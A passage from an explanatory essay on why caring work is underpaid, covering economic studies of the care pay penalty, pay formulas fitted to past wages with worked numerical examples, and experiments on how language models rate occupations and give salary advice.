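Because the model adjusts for the share of women, the 5% is a penalty for caring on top of any penalty for working in a female-dominated job. England and colleagues suggest that people connect care with mothering, and so see patience and empathy as natural gifts but an administrator's skills as hard-won. They also offer explanations unrelated to low esteem. Children and sick people often can't pay for the care they need, so the wage depends on what relatives or taxpayers will pay. Care is also hard to make more productive. A factory can raise output per worker by buying machines, while a nursery still needs adults in the room. If nursery pay keeps up with factory pay, care becomes steadily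 more expensive relative to goods, and the people paying for it may refuse to pay.

### What economists say instead

Economists usually start with workers' preferences. Suppose some people enjoy caring enough to do it for $18 an hour, while everyone else wants $22. If care homes need only a few staff, they can hire all of them at $18, and caring will seem to carry a wage penalty of $4. If they need more staff than there are people who enjoy the work, they have to offer $22, and the penalty disappears. Economists call the $4 gap a compensating differential, because the pleasure of the work makes up for the lower wage.

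England and colleagues accept that this may be part of the reason, but reply that most jobs attract people who like them, such as scientists who enjoy discovery and managers who enjoy being in control. They also suspect that economists offer this explanation more readily when the work is something women used to do at home.

If preferences explain the care pay penalty, growing demand for carers should shrink it even if nobody's opinion of caring changes. If the cause is devaluation, pay will stay low until voters, patients and employers are willing to spend more on care. Hirsch and Manzella point out that devaluation fits quite easily into ordinary economics as a reason for low demand.

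They also tried a finer measure of the penalty. Instead of sorting jobs into care and non-care, they used O*NET, a database of American job descriptions, to score every occupation on how much "assisting and caring" and concern for others it involves. They then followed about 41,000 people who changed occupation from one year to the next. A rise of one standard deviation in caring went with a 2% fall in wages. Simple comparisons between workers had given larger penalties, especially for men, so some of the low pay in caring jobs seems to reflect who takes them.

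Their figure is smaller than England and colleagues' but doesn't contradict it, because theirs is for a change of one standard deviation on a continuous scale, while England and colleagues' is for a move between care and non-care work. Both estimates are based only on people who switch occupations, so someone who has worked in childcare for thirty years contributes nothing to the estimate of what childcare pays relative to other work.

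To adjust for skill, these studies rely on official job descriptions, in which analysts have scored how demanding each occupation is. If the analysts underrated the skill involved in calming a frightened patient, the adjustment would make underpaid carers look fairly paid. Johnson and Solon used such scores in *Pay Differences Between Women's and Men's Jobs* (1984), and mention that the committee behind the scores had admitted they were arbitrary and of dubious validity.

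### Whether women's arrival lowers pay

Occupations with more women pay less, which could happen in two ways. Pay might fall after women arrive, as the devaluation thesis implies. Or low pay might come first, if employers prefer men and men take the best-paid jobs, leaving women the rest.

Levanon, England and Allison (2009), in *Occupational Feminization and Pay*, used US census data from 1950 to 2000 to test whether the share of women in an occupation predicted its later pay, and whether its pay predicted the later share of women. Their models controlled for any feature of an occupation that did not change over the period. They found substantial evidence that a higher share of women led to lower pay, and only scant evidence that lower pay led to a higher share of women.

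This is the strongest evidence for devaluation because it follows the same occupations for half a century. But it can't rule out other changes within an occupation that coincided with women's arrival. If clerical work became more routine over the same decades that women took it over, pay might have fallen for that reason.

Crowding is another possibility. If employers keep women out of many occupations, more of them compete for the remaining jobs and wages there fall, even if everybody thinks highly of the work. Hirsch and Manzella think this describes the American labour market well for the first three-quarters of the twentieth century and less accurately since.

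Johnson and Solon examined how much a comparable-worth law would narrow the pay gap between men and women. In a 1978 survey of more than 43,000 workers, women's average hourly pay was 33.7% below men's. After adjusting for education, experience, industry and other characteristics, they estimated that an all-female occupation paid women 8.6% less and men 15.5% less than an all-male one. If a law abolished those penalties, the gap would fall only to 31.8%.

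The effect is so small because abolishing the penalties would raise men's pay as well as women's. The average woman worked in an occupation that was 71% female, and the average man in one that was 21% female. On the logarithmic scale that economists use for wages, the penalties are 0.090 for women and 0.168 for men. Abolishing them would raise women's pay by 0.090 × 0.71, or 0.064, and men's by 0.168 × 0.21, or 0.035. The gap would therefore shrink by 0.029, which is 7% of the total of 0.411.

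The result depends heavily on the adjustment for industry. Without any adjustments, the same calculation would show about a quarter of the gap closing. Johnson and Solon adjust for industry because a comparable-worth law applies only within a firm. It can require a hospital to compare its nurses with its technicians, but not a nursery to match the wages of a car factory.

That adjustment is right for predicting what such a law would do, but not for measuring how far society undervalues women's work. If a whole industry pays badly because most of its workers are women, the adjustment removes that effect from the estimate. Although the average raise would be small, a woman in an all-female occupation would gain about 9% by the same estimates.

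### A century of books

Surveys began too late to show how people ranked work in 1900, so researchers have turned to old texts. They train a separate set of word embeddings on the writing of each decade and compare the sets. If a word starts to appear near different words, its position in the embeddings changes.

Garg, Schiebinger, Jurafsky and Zou (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, measured whether the name of each occupation was closer, in word embeddings, to words for women or to words for men. They found that these associations followed the share of women in occupations, as recorded in the census, over the twentieth century. Occupations became less strongly associated with one sex over time. Words for competence and intelligence also moved closer to words for women, particularly from the 1960s.

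This is a history of whom writers associated with which jobs, not of how highly they rated those jobs. Writers could stop treating "nurse" as a female word and still regard nursing as a lesser occupation than surgery.

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, came closer to measuring rank, using millions of English-language books from 1900 to 1999. For pairs of opposites such as "rich" and "poor", they subtracted the second word's numbers from the first's and averaged the results. The average is a direction in the embedding that runs from poverty to wealth, and a word's position along it shows how strongly the books connect that word with money. They built similar directions for education, cultivated taste, morality, gender and other aspects of class.

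The markers of class changed continually over the century, but the dimensions of class, such as wealth, education and cultivated taste, kept much the same relation to one another. The main exception was education, which became closely tied to wealth regardless of its connection with cultivated taste. A society can apparently keep the same broad idea of what high status consists of while particular activities gain or lose status.

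Books are a biased record because people educated enough to publish wrote them. They are also a large part of language models' training data, so the bias is useful evidence about what those models learn from.

### Signs of movement

If Topol is right, employers will pay more for empathy as machines take over diagnosis. Demand for social skills was growing well before generative AI. Deming (2017), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, found that the share of American workers in jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points between 1980 and 2012. Employment and wages grew especially strongly in jobs that needed both mathematical and social skills.

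Deming was mainly interested in teamwork, which helps colleagues divide up tasks efficiently. A consultant who is good in meetings and a surgeon who runs an operating theatre well both have social skills in this sense. Higher pay for these skills doesn't imply higher pay for sitting with a dying patient. Hirsch and Manzella, who measured caring more directly, found that the average amount of caring in American jobs rose steadily but only slightly over nearly thirty years, and that men's and women's jobs did not converge in this respect.

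Esteem for analytical work may have fallen a little. *Changing Work, Unchanged Status* reports that Americans gave less credit in 2012 than in 1989 to jobs built on non-routine cognitive tasks, a decline that came a decade before modern chatbots. It suggests that populism after the financial crisis was the cause. If so, the decline had nothing to do with scarcity.

The analyses by Klein Teeselink and Adkins, described earlier, offer only indirect evidence about Topol's prediction, because neither shows whether employers have started to pay extra for caring.

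Job advertisements are recent and list the skills that employers want. If more of them mentioned empathy, that would show only that employers ask for it more often, which they can do without paying more for it. Advertised salaries are more relevant but easy to misread, as the JavaScript example showed. If advertisements for managers start to list empathy, empathy will seem valuable simply because managers earn more.

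A better test would repeat Hirsch and Manzella's analysis of people who change jobs, using data from the years since 2022. If Topol is right, the 2% penalty should shrink, especially where software has taken over the technical part of the work. The test would also have to separate out pay rises caused by a staff shortage or a tribunal ruling.

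## Why a model fitted to past pay reproduces past weights

Employers were fitting formulas to existing pay decades before they could buy machine-learning systems. Pay specialists call the method policy-capturing. *Wage-Adjustment Approaches to Overcoming Discrimination*, a chapter of the US National Academies' 1981 report *Women, Work, and Wages*, describes how it works. The employer picks features of jobs that probably affect pay, such as skill, effort, responsibility and working conditions, and scores every job on them. A statistical procedure called multiple regression then gives each feature a weight, so that the weighted scores add up as closely as possible to what the jobs already pay. The employer can use the formula to set pay for new jobs, or to adjust pay for jobs that pay more or less than it predicts.

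Some employers instead choose the weights in advance. New York State, for example, gives 30% to education and experience, according to an undated guide from the public employees' union PEF.

The National Academies committee wrote that policy-capturing produces rankings close to the existing pay ranking because "that is what they are designed to do". If discrimination has lowered some wages, the formula's weights will reproduce that discrimination. The committee wrote that an employer may accept this because the formula keeps customary pay relationships mostly intact, which avoids disruption, and because a formula based on local market wages helps with recruitment.

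The weights also depend on which features the employer scores, because regression can't give any weight to a skill that nobody scored. Many schemes began in factories, so they counted knowledge of the shop floor, responsibility for equipment, strength and hazards. Measuring skill by years of schooling favours clerical work, which women mostly did, while measuring it by training on the job favours the crafts, which men mostly did.

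### What New York paid for

In 1982 New York State and one of its unions agreed to pay for a study of whether the sex and race of workers affected state salaries. For *The New York State Pay Equity Study* (1986), Steinberg, Haignere and colleagues sent 36,812 state workers a questionnaire about what their jobs involved and received 25,852 usable replies. Workers chose from fixed answers to simply worded questions, so that people who wrote well couldn't make their jobs look harder. The researchers averaged the answers for each job title and combined related questions into scales.

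Four of the questions made up a scale called "contact with difficult clients". They covered how serious clients' problems were, how many patients or inmates the worker served, and how much the job involved emotionally troubled people and the sick or injured. This scale is the study's closest thing to a measure of caring, although it would also count the work of prison guards.

Steinberg and colleagues then fitted the scores to salary grades, using the 1,601 job titles with at least four workers. New York had 38 grades, each paying about 5% more than the one below. Every score ran from 0 to 1, so a feature's weight is the difference in grades between two otherwise alike jobs, one with the highest score on that feature and one with the lowest. The table gives some of the weights from two versions of the formula. The second also included the share of women and the share of Black and Hispanic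 workers in each job.

| Feature of the job | Weight in the basic formula | Weight with the workforce shares included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education required | 11.83 | 11.86 |
| Mental demands | 8.74 | 7.63 |
| Experience required | 8.47 | 7.80 |
| Complexity of writing | 5.87 | 5.57 |
| Management and supervision | 4.54 | 4.98 |
| Communication with the public | −1.46 | −1.53 |
| Unfavourable working conditions | −2.07 | −3.14 |
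| Contact with difficult clients | no net effect | no net effect |
| Share of women | not included | −2.02 |

The basic formula used 15 features and accounted for nearly 90% of the variation in salary grade. Jobs that involved answering complaints and dealing with upset members of the public were in lower grades than otherwise similar jobs. Looking after sick or troubled people made no difference to the grade. A hospital job and an office job with the same requirements for education, experience and so on would get the same grade, even if the hospital job involved disturbed patients.

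Computer programming had no net effect on pay either, which doesn't fit the idea that employers simply reward technical skill and ignore care. New York mostly paid for education and experience, so programmers presumably earned more only where their jobs required more of either.

### A worked example

An invented employer shows how a formula can undervalue caring even when the employer does pay for it. Suppose hourly pay in dollars follows this rule:

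pay = 10 + 2T + C − 6F

T is technical skill and C is caring skill, both scored from 0 to 10. F is the share of women in the job, from 0 to 1. The employer pays $2 for each point of technical skill and $1 for each point of caring skill, then deducts up to $6 depending on the share of women in the job.

A technician's job scores 9 for technical skill and 2 for caring, and 20% of the technicians are women. It pays 10 + 18 + 2 − 1.20, or $28.80. A carer's job scores 6 and 8, and 80% of the carers are women. It pays 10 + 12 + 8 − 4.80, or $25.20. Without the deduction, both jobs would pay $30.

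Now suppose a developer fits a model to this employer's pay records, using only the two skill scores. Suppose also that the share of women in every job is exactly a tenth of its caring score, as it is in these two. The deduction of 6F is then the same as 0.6C, so the pay rule becomes:

pay = 10 + 2T + 0.4C

The model fits every wage perfectly, and it gives caring a weight of 0.4 instead of 1. The developer gave the model no data on the workers' sex. But the deduction rises in step with caring skill, so the model's weight for caring includes the deduction. Testing the model against more of the same employer's records wouldn't reveal a problem, because the predictions would all be right.

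Even an inexact link between women and caring lowers the fitted weight on caring. Among jobs with equal technical skill, that weight will be 1 minus 6 times the average rise in F, the share of women, for each extra point of caring. If the share rises by 5 percentage points instead of 10, the weight is 0.7. If women are no more common in caring jobs than in others, the weight is 1, and the deduction shows up as errors in the predictions.

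The same thing happens in a neural network, which has no single weight for caring but is still trained to predict recorded pay. Leaving out the workers' sex makes it harder to separate the deduction from the price of caring, even though leaving it out may seem fair.

### Taking the deduction out

The National Academies committee proposed a two-step correction. First, the analyst includes the share of women in each job when fitting the formula, so that the deduction gets its own weight. Then, when using the formula to set pay, the analyst assigns every job the average share of women.

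Suppose the invented employer also has paramedics. Their job scores 6 for technical skill and 8 for caring, the same as the carer's, but only 30% of them are women, so it pays $28.20. The two jobs differ by $3 in pay and by 0.5 in the share of women, so the share of women gets a weight of −6 and the weight on caring goes back to 1.

The average share of women across the three jobs is 0.433. Using that figure instead of each job's own share gives all three jobs a wage of $27.40 an hour. If the jobs have equal numbers of workers, the total wage bill stays the same. The carer gains $2.20 an hour, while the technician loses $1.40 and the paramedic loses 80 cents. An employer who doesn't want to cut anyone's pay could instead set the share to zero, which raises everyone's wage to $30 and increases the wage bill.

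The correction fails if the data don't include the paramedics or some other job in which the level of caring doesn't match the share of women. A weight of 1 for caring with a deduction of 6 then fits the pay records perfectly, but so do a weight of 0.4 with no deduction and a weight of 2 with a deduction of 16. The software may drop one of the features or pick a combination by some technical convention, but the records contain no evidence for one combination over another, and adding a million more with the same pattern wouldn't change that.

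Even when caring and the share of women don't vary exactly together, the estimates of their weights can be imprecise. If caring and the share of women have a correlation of 0.95, and neither is correlated with technical skill, the margin of error on the caring weight is about three times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated.

In New York, the researchers did find a deduction for jobs held by women. An all-female job was 8.1 grades below an all-male one before they accounted for what the jobs involved. When the formula included the 15 job features, the difference was 2.02 grades, or about 10% in pay. They found no significant separate effect for the share of Black and Hispanic workers.

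But in New York the correction barely changed the weights on the tasks. The weight on communication with the public went from −1.46 to −1.53, and contact with difficult clients still added nothing to pay. In the invented example, by contrast, the correction raises the weight on caring from 0.4 to 1. So New York seems to have had two separate problems, if both are problems. It paid less for jobs that women did, and it paid nothing extra for some of the tasks that caring involves. The correction deals only with the lower pay for women's jobs.

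Steinberg and colleagues also fitted a formula to the 464 job titles in which at least 90% of the workers were men and at least 90% were white. In that formula, the weight on communication with the public was even lower, at −3.38. A deduction for women's work can hardly explain a penalty within jobs that few women do. Perhaps contact with the public was typical of junior posts in some way that the other features did not measure. But only four of these titles came from the bargaining unit for institutional staff, so the figure may not apply to hands-on care.

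Steinberg and colleagues call policy-capturing "essentially conservative", and they left the state to decide whether to start paying for job features it ignored. Their estimates still implied substantial raises. The jobs they reviewed were on average 1.6 grades too low (roughly 8% in pay) by the corrected formula and about 2.9 grades too low (roughly 15%) by the formula for white men's jobs. Low-graded clerical and health-care jobs were often four or five grades too low.

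In 1981 the committee described its statistical corrections as completely untried. *Pay Equity and Women's Wage Increases* (Hartmann and Aaronson, 1994) reports that by 1989 twenty states had programmes to raise pay in their female-dominated job classes. Some of those states may not have used the committee's methods.

### What the share of women might stand for

The correction assumes that the share of women affects pay only through discrimination. That share might instead be a proxy for something the employer has good reason to pay for but the analyst left out, such as training in mathematics, the committee's example.

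The invented employer can illustrate this too. Suppose it makes no deduction for women at all, starts from $4 instead of $10, and pays up to $6 for mathematical training. Call this training M, scored from 0 to 1, and suppose that each job's score happens to equal its share of men. The rule is now:

pay = 4 + 2T + C + 6M

The technician scores 0.8 for mathematics and earns $28.80, and the carer scores 0.2 and earns $25.20, the same wages as before. An analyst who didn't score mathematics would find a $6 deduction for women and would remove a difference that the employer could defend.

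The committee replied that whoever designs the pay scheme should have to identify and measure such features, not just suggest that they might exist. This seems a fair rule for a dispute, because the employer is best placed to know what it is paying for. But the rule only assigns the burden of proof, so the weight on the share of women still doesn't measure discrimination. The committee more or less accepts this in a note, where it says that an unexplained difference includes the effect of everything unmeasured and any measurement errors. It recommends treating the difference as a sign of probable discrimination until someone shows otherwise.

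The objection is hard to dismiss because measuring job content removed three quarters of the original gap in New York, and a sixteenth feature might have removed more. The committee itself suggested adding the average experience of the people in each job, because men tended to have more experience. New York's formula included the experience a job required, but not the experience its workers had.

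Leaving out a feature can also hide a deduction. Go back to the original employer, which does deduct $6, and suppose that the share of women is again always a tenth of the caring score. This time the questionnaire has no questions about caring skill. The analyst fits pay to technical skill and the share of women, and gets:

pay = 10 + 2T + 4F

Women's jobs now appear to earn a bonus of up to $4. The employer would conclude that it overpays them, because the formula counts payment for caring as payment for being female. If the usual job descriptions overlook the skill in care work, corrections of this kind may therefore be too small.

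Economists make a different objection, that the fitted weights may already be about right. In *Comparable Worth in the Public Sector*, Ehrenberg and Smith (1984) describe a competitive labour market in which anyone can move between occupations. In such a market, the price of each skill reflects what employers gain from it and how workers feel about the jobs that use it. If women earned less, it would be because of their own preferences, such as wanting jobs without travel or long hours. An evaluator who changed the weights would replace those preferences with a personal opinion.

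Ehrenberg and Smith don't claim that the real labour market is like this. They mention barriers that keep women out of some occupations, and they report considerable evidence that employers of hospital nurses and schoolteachers have monopsony power, meaning that these employers face so little competition for staff that they can hold wages down. A model fitted to nurses' pay would then give nursing skills too low a weight, even by the economists' own standard.

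### When the right weight changes

Suppose the invented employer stops deducting money for women's work, perhaps after a court ruling. The true weight on caring rises at once from 0.4 to 1. The developer retrains the model every year on the last ten years of pay records, with the same mix of jobs and the same number of records in each year. After three years, seven of the ten years still come from the old regime, and the fitted weight is:

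(7 × 0.4 + 3 × 1) / 10 = 0.58

The carer, who scores 8 for caring, should now earn $30 an hour, but the model's estimate is $26.64. The estimate will not reach $30 until all the old records have dropped out of the data, seven years later.

The developer could use only the last three years of records and get the right answer immediately, but the model would then have less than a third of the data. This matters little for nurses but a good deal for rare jobs, which might have only a handful of records from those three years. Developers who want their models to cover as many job titles as possible therefore have a reason to keep the old data.

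According to Ehrenberg and Smith, a job's worth to an employer changes with the technology, the equipment and the number of people already doing the work, so job evaluations need constant updating. Older methods of setting pay often kept up with these changes much less well than a model retrained each year would. When Steinberg and colleagues began their study, New York was using a 1937 system last revised in the mid-1950s. A model trained on ten years of data would at least have reflected changes sooner.

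### When the model's estimates become pay

The calculation so far assumes that the model's estimates do not affect wages. If employers use those estimates to set wages, the resulting feedback loop makes the old weight last longer.

Suppose that after the court ruling half of all employers pay the true weight of 1 for caring, while the other half pay the weight in the latest model. In the first year the model's weight is still 0.4, so the average weight in that year's records is 0.7. The developer adds these records, drops the oldest year and retrains. After three years the fitted weight is 0.49, compared with 0.58 if all employers had paid the true weight. After ten years it is 0.78, compared with 1. If every employer followed the model, the weight would stay at 0.4 indefinitely, and the model would predict pay perfectly every year.

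Simple feedback like this delays the change but doesn't prevent it, as long as some employers keep paying the true weight. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a feedback loop can even fix a whole population on a false belief. They discuss beliefs and values in general, not pay.

In one mathematical model, a group of people and an AI system all estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every person takes a slightly inaccurate measurement and combines it with the AI's current estimate. The AI computes its estimate from the people's beliefs, but the people don't allow for this, so they count their own opinions again as new evidence. Their confidence grows faster than the evidence justifies.

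The outcome depends on the number of people multiplied by the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and by the weight each person gives to the AI's. Everyone eventually arrives at the truth if this product is below 1, but the group is certain to end up confident in a wrong answer if it is above 1. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 if both weights are above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues add that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so a large population won't necessarily push the product above 1.

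Employers could make the same mistake. A hospital might find that its wages match a commercial benchmark and take this as independent confirmation, although the benchmark's data came from hospitals that had checked their own wages against it. But an employer that pays carers too little will have trouble filling its vacancies, and unfilled vacancies are harder to ignore than evidence against an opinion. The pressure to raise pay is weaker where one public body employs most carers, or where a fixed budget stops the employer from raising it.

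Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 agents, each a copy of a small language model with an opinion taken from an online debating forum. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was another copy of the model that only summarised the agents' own opinions. On all four topics the group converged on a view close to one extreme. The agents received no new facts, so the simulation doesn't show what would happen if they encountered evidence against their views.

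Their real-world data were 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, mainly ideas about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the older GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could test, although for one update the result depended on how they measured variety. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six estimates pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

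They describe this as early evidence and say they can't rule out other causes. It also bears only indirectly on how people value work, because people can talk about a narrower range of ideas without becoming more attached to an old ranking of jobs. The case for a feedback loop in pay therefore depends mainly on the arithmetic and on how many employers follow the models.

### Present-day versions

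An employer no longer needs a survey like New York's to fit a pay formula. *Policy Capturing National Wage Data Using O\*NET and DOT Job Components*, a master's thesis by Parker (2011), used national median wages and the scores for 41 work activities in the O\*NET job descriptions. A stepwise procedure for picking the best predictors selected analysing data, thinking creatively and giving advice. These three accounted for 58% of the variation in pay among the 496 occupations used for fitting and 49% among 248 others. Earlier studies within single organisations had typically accounted for 78% to 90%.

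Parker's formula gives no weight to assisting and caring for others, which is one of the 41 activities but not one of the three the formula uses. Parker kept only three to make a fair comparison with an older database that had three. The omission shows how a procedure that looks only for accuracy can leave an activity out altogether, but it doesn't show that caring has no connection with pay. Parker cautiously suggests that small companies could set wages from such databases if they can't afford consultants.

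The job-title model that Decker and Hanowell built at ADP uses no scores at all. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. They say it resembles the algorithms in many commercial pay benchmarks, except that those also use information such as industry and location. Such a model doesn't need to be given the number of women in a job, because a title like "nanny" or "welder" already gives a strong hint.

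Decker and Hanowell mainly advise giving models more context. This should make the predictions more accurate, which helps an employer who wants to know the going rate but not one who wants to know what the work is worth. In the invented example, any extra input that correlates with the share of women, such as the industry or the number of part-time staff, would help the model reproduce the $6 deduction more exactly.

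They also warn against treating the patterns as causal. Driving jobs whose titles mention a commercial licence pay more than other driving jobs, but an employer who deleted "Class A" from a title and still required the licence wouldn't necessarily lower the pay. Similarly, a low estimate for a title with "care" in it doesn't show that caring causes the low pay. Their comparisons cover technology, customer service and skilled trades, with no category for care work.

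Past pay can also influence which work AI developers focus on. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built to measure how well AI does professional work. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP and looked for the five occupations in each with the largest total wages, counting only occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. This gave 44 occupations.

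Total wages are the number of workers multiplied by their average pay, so low pay lowers an occupation's rank on this measure. A million care assistants on $35,000 earn $35 billion and would rank below 400,000 analysts on $100,000, who earn $40 billion. If the assistants got a 20% raise, they would earn $42 billion and rank above the analysts, without any change in the work.

The digital rule probably keeps more care work out of GDPval than the wage rule does, since care occupations employ many people and some would rank high on total wages. The test also leaves out physical tasks and tasks that require people to communicate with each other. Nursing is included, but its tasks sound more like paperwork than time with patients. A nurse among the experts praised them for requiring "a keen ear for the physician's words" and professional formatting.

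Patwardhan and colleagues also put a dollar value on each task by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. Both rules suit their stated purpose of judging how AI might affect the economy. But a developer who used the same figures to decide where better tools would do the most good would be treating an hour of badly paid work as less important than an hour of well-paid work.

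## Experiments on how language models rate jobs and advise on pay

A chatbot has no pay formula that shows how much weight it gives to caring, so researchers ask it questions and study the answers. A few have asked models to score jobs, which bears directly on how models value work. Many more have asked models to advise men and women or to choose between them. Those results are harder to use here because they concern how models treat individuals.

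Kmetty and colleagues found that the structure of occupations in their word embeddings, an older language technology, was fundamentally similar to that in prestige surveys. This gave good reason to expect that chatbots would rank jobs too. A chatbot is easier to study because anyone can ask it directly how much prestige a job has.

### GPT-4 and the British public

In an early experiment in 2023, Gmyrek and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings of jobs with those of the 2,429 people in the British survey of prestige and social value. Each person used a slider to rate about 245 titles from 0 to 100, out of a list of 580. The list covered 576 occupations plus students, retired people, homemakers and the unemployed. One group of 1,219 people rated prestige and another of 1,210 rated social value, so nobody's answers on one scale could affect their answers on the other. The researchers deliberately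 left both terms undefined.

The researchers gave GPT-4 one job title at a time and told it to answer as an average UK resident would. They went through the list 50 times for each scale and averaged the scores.

| | Prestige | Social value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with the public, all 580 titles | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Correlation among professionals | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Correlation among service and sales workers | 0.89 | 0.92 |
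| Correlation among clerical workers | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Average score from the public | 45.9 | 48.9 |
| Average score from GPT-4 | 54.1 | 63.5 |

The weak fit for clerical jobs may arise partly because these jobs have similar scores, which would allow errors of ordinary size to change their order. Even so, GPT-4 would be a poor substitute for a survey of clerical work, much of which women do.

These groups are too broad to show how GPT-4 rated care work relative to technical work. Professionals include both nurses and software developers, and service and sales workers include care assistants as well as waiters. As with the prestige surveys, high correlations could hide errors in its ratings of care jobs.

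GPT-4's scores were also higher than the public's on average, especially for social value. Gmyrek and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how far each GPT-4 score was from GPT-4's average and how far each public score was from the public's average. For example, the public gave lifeguards 69.2 for social value and GPT-4 gave them 70.0. But the public's score was 20 points above its average and GPT-4's was only 6 points above its own, so GPT-4 rated lifeguards lower relative to other jobs than the public did.

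A similar problem can arise when models grade work. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared models with workers as judges of responses to occupational tasks. Models could agree with workers on the order of the responses but disagree on their scores or on which were acceptable. This is a serious limitation for setting pay, because an employer has to offer a specific amount of money.

### Where GPT-4 and the public disagreed

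After the correction, GPT-4's ratings differed from the public's by more than half a standard deviation on 110 titles for prestige and 132 for social value, or roughly a fifth of the list. GPT-4 rated several new digital jobs higher than the public did. It gave people who train chatbots to converse 60.5 for social value, while the public gave them 28.9. It also rated data miners and email marketers much higher.

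GPT-4 also overrated tattooists, and it gave charity collectors 57.8 for prestige when the public gave them 31.8, so a bias towards technology would not explain all its errors. Firefighters were among the jobs it underrated most for social value.

GPT-4 also rated lifeguards lower on prestige than the public did, at 45.3 compared with 57.3. The reasons in its written explanation included that the job doesn't typically require an advanced degree and is often done by students and other young people. Gmyrek and colleagues suggest that the model may give too much weight to formal requirements and too little to a job's social role. If it did this generally, it would underrate much childcare and elder care, which people often enter without a degree. But the evidence for this is weak, because charity collectors don't need a degree either, and a model's explanation of a score may not describe what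 produced it.

### Reproducing a ranking without endorsing it

Because the prompt asked GPT-4 for the view of an average UK resident, the high correlations show that it could describe a ranking, but not that it would recommend one.

GPT-4's top five jobs for prestige were cardiologist, judge, psychiatrist, robotics engineer and general practitioner. Its top five for social value were ambulance paramedic, general practitioner, cardiologist, nurse practitioner and women's shelter supervisor. The job titles and the imagined respondent were the same for both ratings.

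This result is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that training leaves a model with a single ranking of work that appears whatever the question. The choice of criterion also matters to anyone designing a careers service. Advice based on prestige would favour robotics engineers over shelter supervisors, while advice based on social value might do the reverse. If the designer doesn't specify either criterion, the model will still produce some ranking, but this experiment doesn't show which one.

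GPT-4's prestige scores most closely matched those of white respondents over 25, and least closely matched those of non-white men of all ages and non-white women over 55. Non-white men over 55 gave many service, sales and machine-operating jobs more prestige than white women of the same age did, and gave professional and managerial jobs less. Only a fifth of these men were born in the UK, and Gmyrek and colleagues think migrants' experience of work may help explain the difference.

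When the researchers told GPT-4 to answer as a member of this group, the share of variation that its scores explained rose by only one percentage point. A designer who wanted this group's ranking would have had to ask its members.

Other researchers studying model ratings also ask about society's opinion. In *Developing an occupational prestige scale using Large Language Models* (2024), de Vries, Hill and Ruis created four scales, each for a different facet of prestige. They checked the scales against human ratings and concluded that prompting commercial models can produce valid measures, though with important limitations. For their companion paper, *What do Large Language Models ‘think’ determines occupational prestige?*, they had GPT-4o rate the social status of common occupations and justify the ratings. GPT-4o named several causes of prestige that sociologists already recognise. This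 only weakly supports the sociologists' theories, since the model may have learned them from the sociologists. Gmyrek and colleagues raise the same possibility about the scores themselves, because published prestige studies may be in the training data.

None of this work shows how a model would respond if a user asked for its own judgement of what a job is worth. GPT-4 tended to answer requests for its opinion with a disclaimer that it had none. Current models are several generations newer and may respond differently.

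A better test would be to give a current model two job descriptions without titles, one for caring work and one for technical work, with equal training, responsibility and working conditions. The researcher would ask what each job pays and, in a separate conversation, what each should pay. A lower figure for caring work might accurately describe the market in the first case, but in the second it would be much closer to an endorsement of lower pay. The researcher would have to vary the wording of the questions, since small changes to a prompt can change the answer.

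In an experiment by Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, an AI job title raised models' salary estimates by more than the real premium. This result comes closest to showing that models overvalue a kind of technical work. But the models were estimating pay, and the experiment compared AI jobs with similar jobs outside AI, so it provides little evidence about care work.

### Salaries for invented workers

Pay can also appear in answers to questions that aren't about pay. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, a study of stereotypes, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium invent more than 1.5 million American workers in 41 occupations. The prompt named an occupation and asked for a profile, including a name, gender, ethnicity, salary and short biography.

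The salaries the models gave matched the order of official median earnings across occupations moderately well, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.80. The amounts were less reliable. For chief executives, GPT-4's typical figure was more than twice the official one, and Gemini's was about 15 times the official one.

The models nearly eliminated the pay gap between men and women within occupations. The median gap was $7,592 in men's favour in the official figures, but zero in the profiles from three of the models and $750 in Gemini's. Male software developers in the United States earn about $14,000 more than female ones, but three of the four models gave both the same salary. The comparison covers only 11 to 24 occupations per model, partly because the models often made everyone in an occupation the same sex.

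The models seem to have based salaries on the job and largely ignored who was doing it. This does not describe American pay accurately, although many people would want a pay recommendation to work that way. Recommending pay this way also leaves any underpayment of the whole occupation in place.

Equal pay for men and women in the same job can still leave most of the overall pay gap in place, as an invented example shows. Suppose a care job pays women $38,000 and men $42,000, while a technical job pays women $78,000 and men $82,000. Four fifths of the women do the care job, and four fifths of the men do the technical job. Women earn $46,000 on average and men $74,000, a gap of $28,000. If a model set pay at $40,000 for everyone in the care job and $80,000 for everyone in the technical job, the averages would be $48,000 and $72,000, a gap of $24,000.

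Whether the remaining $24,000 is unjust depends on what the two jobs are worth, which can't be determined from the model's even-handedness within each job or from the real profiles. The rank correlations also don't show whether the models narrowed or widened the gap between jobs such as childcare and software.

Models may also underrepresent low-status work when they choose the occupations. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compared the social roles that models invented with global employment. About 40% of the world's workers have elementary, farming, forestry or fishery jobs, but these jobs consistently made up a smaller share of the invented roles. This affects which work users see, but the comparison did not measure how a model would value a farm labourer's job if asked.

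### Advice to men and women

Models can influence pay more directly by giving salary advice. Born and colleagues ran 86,000 queries in two experiments. In the first, they sent 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiating advice, posing as marketing managers, IT managers and management consultants aged 35 or 45 who stated their gender. All else equal, the advice set men's salary targets $2,408 higher on average.

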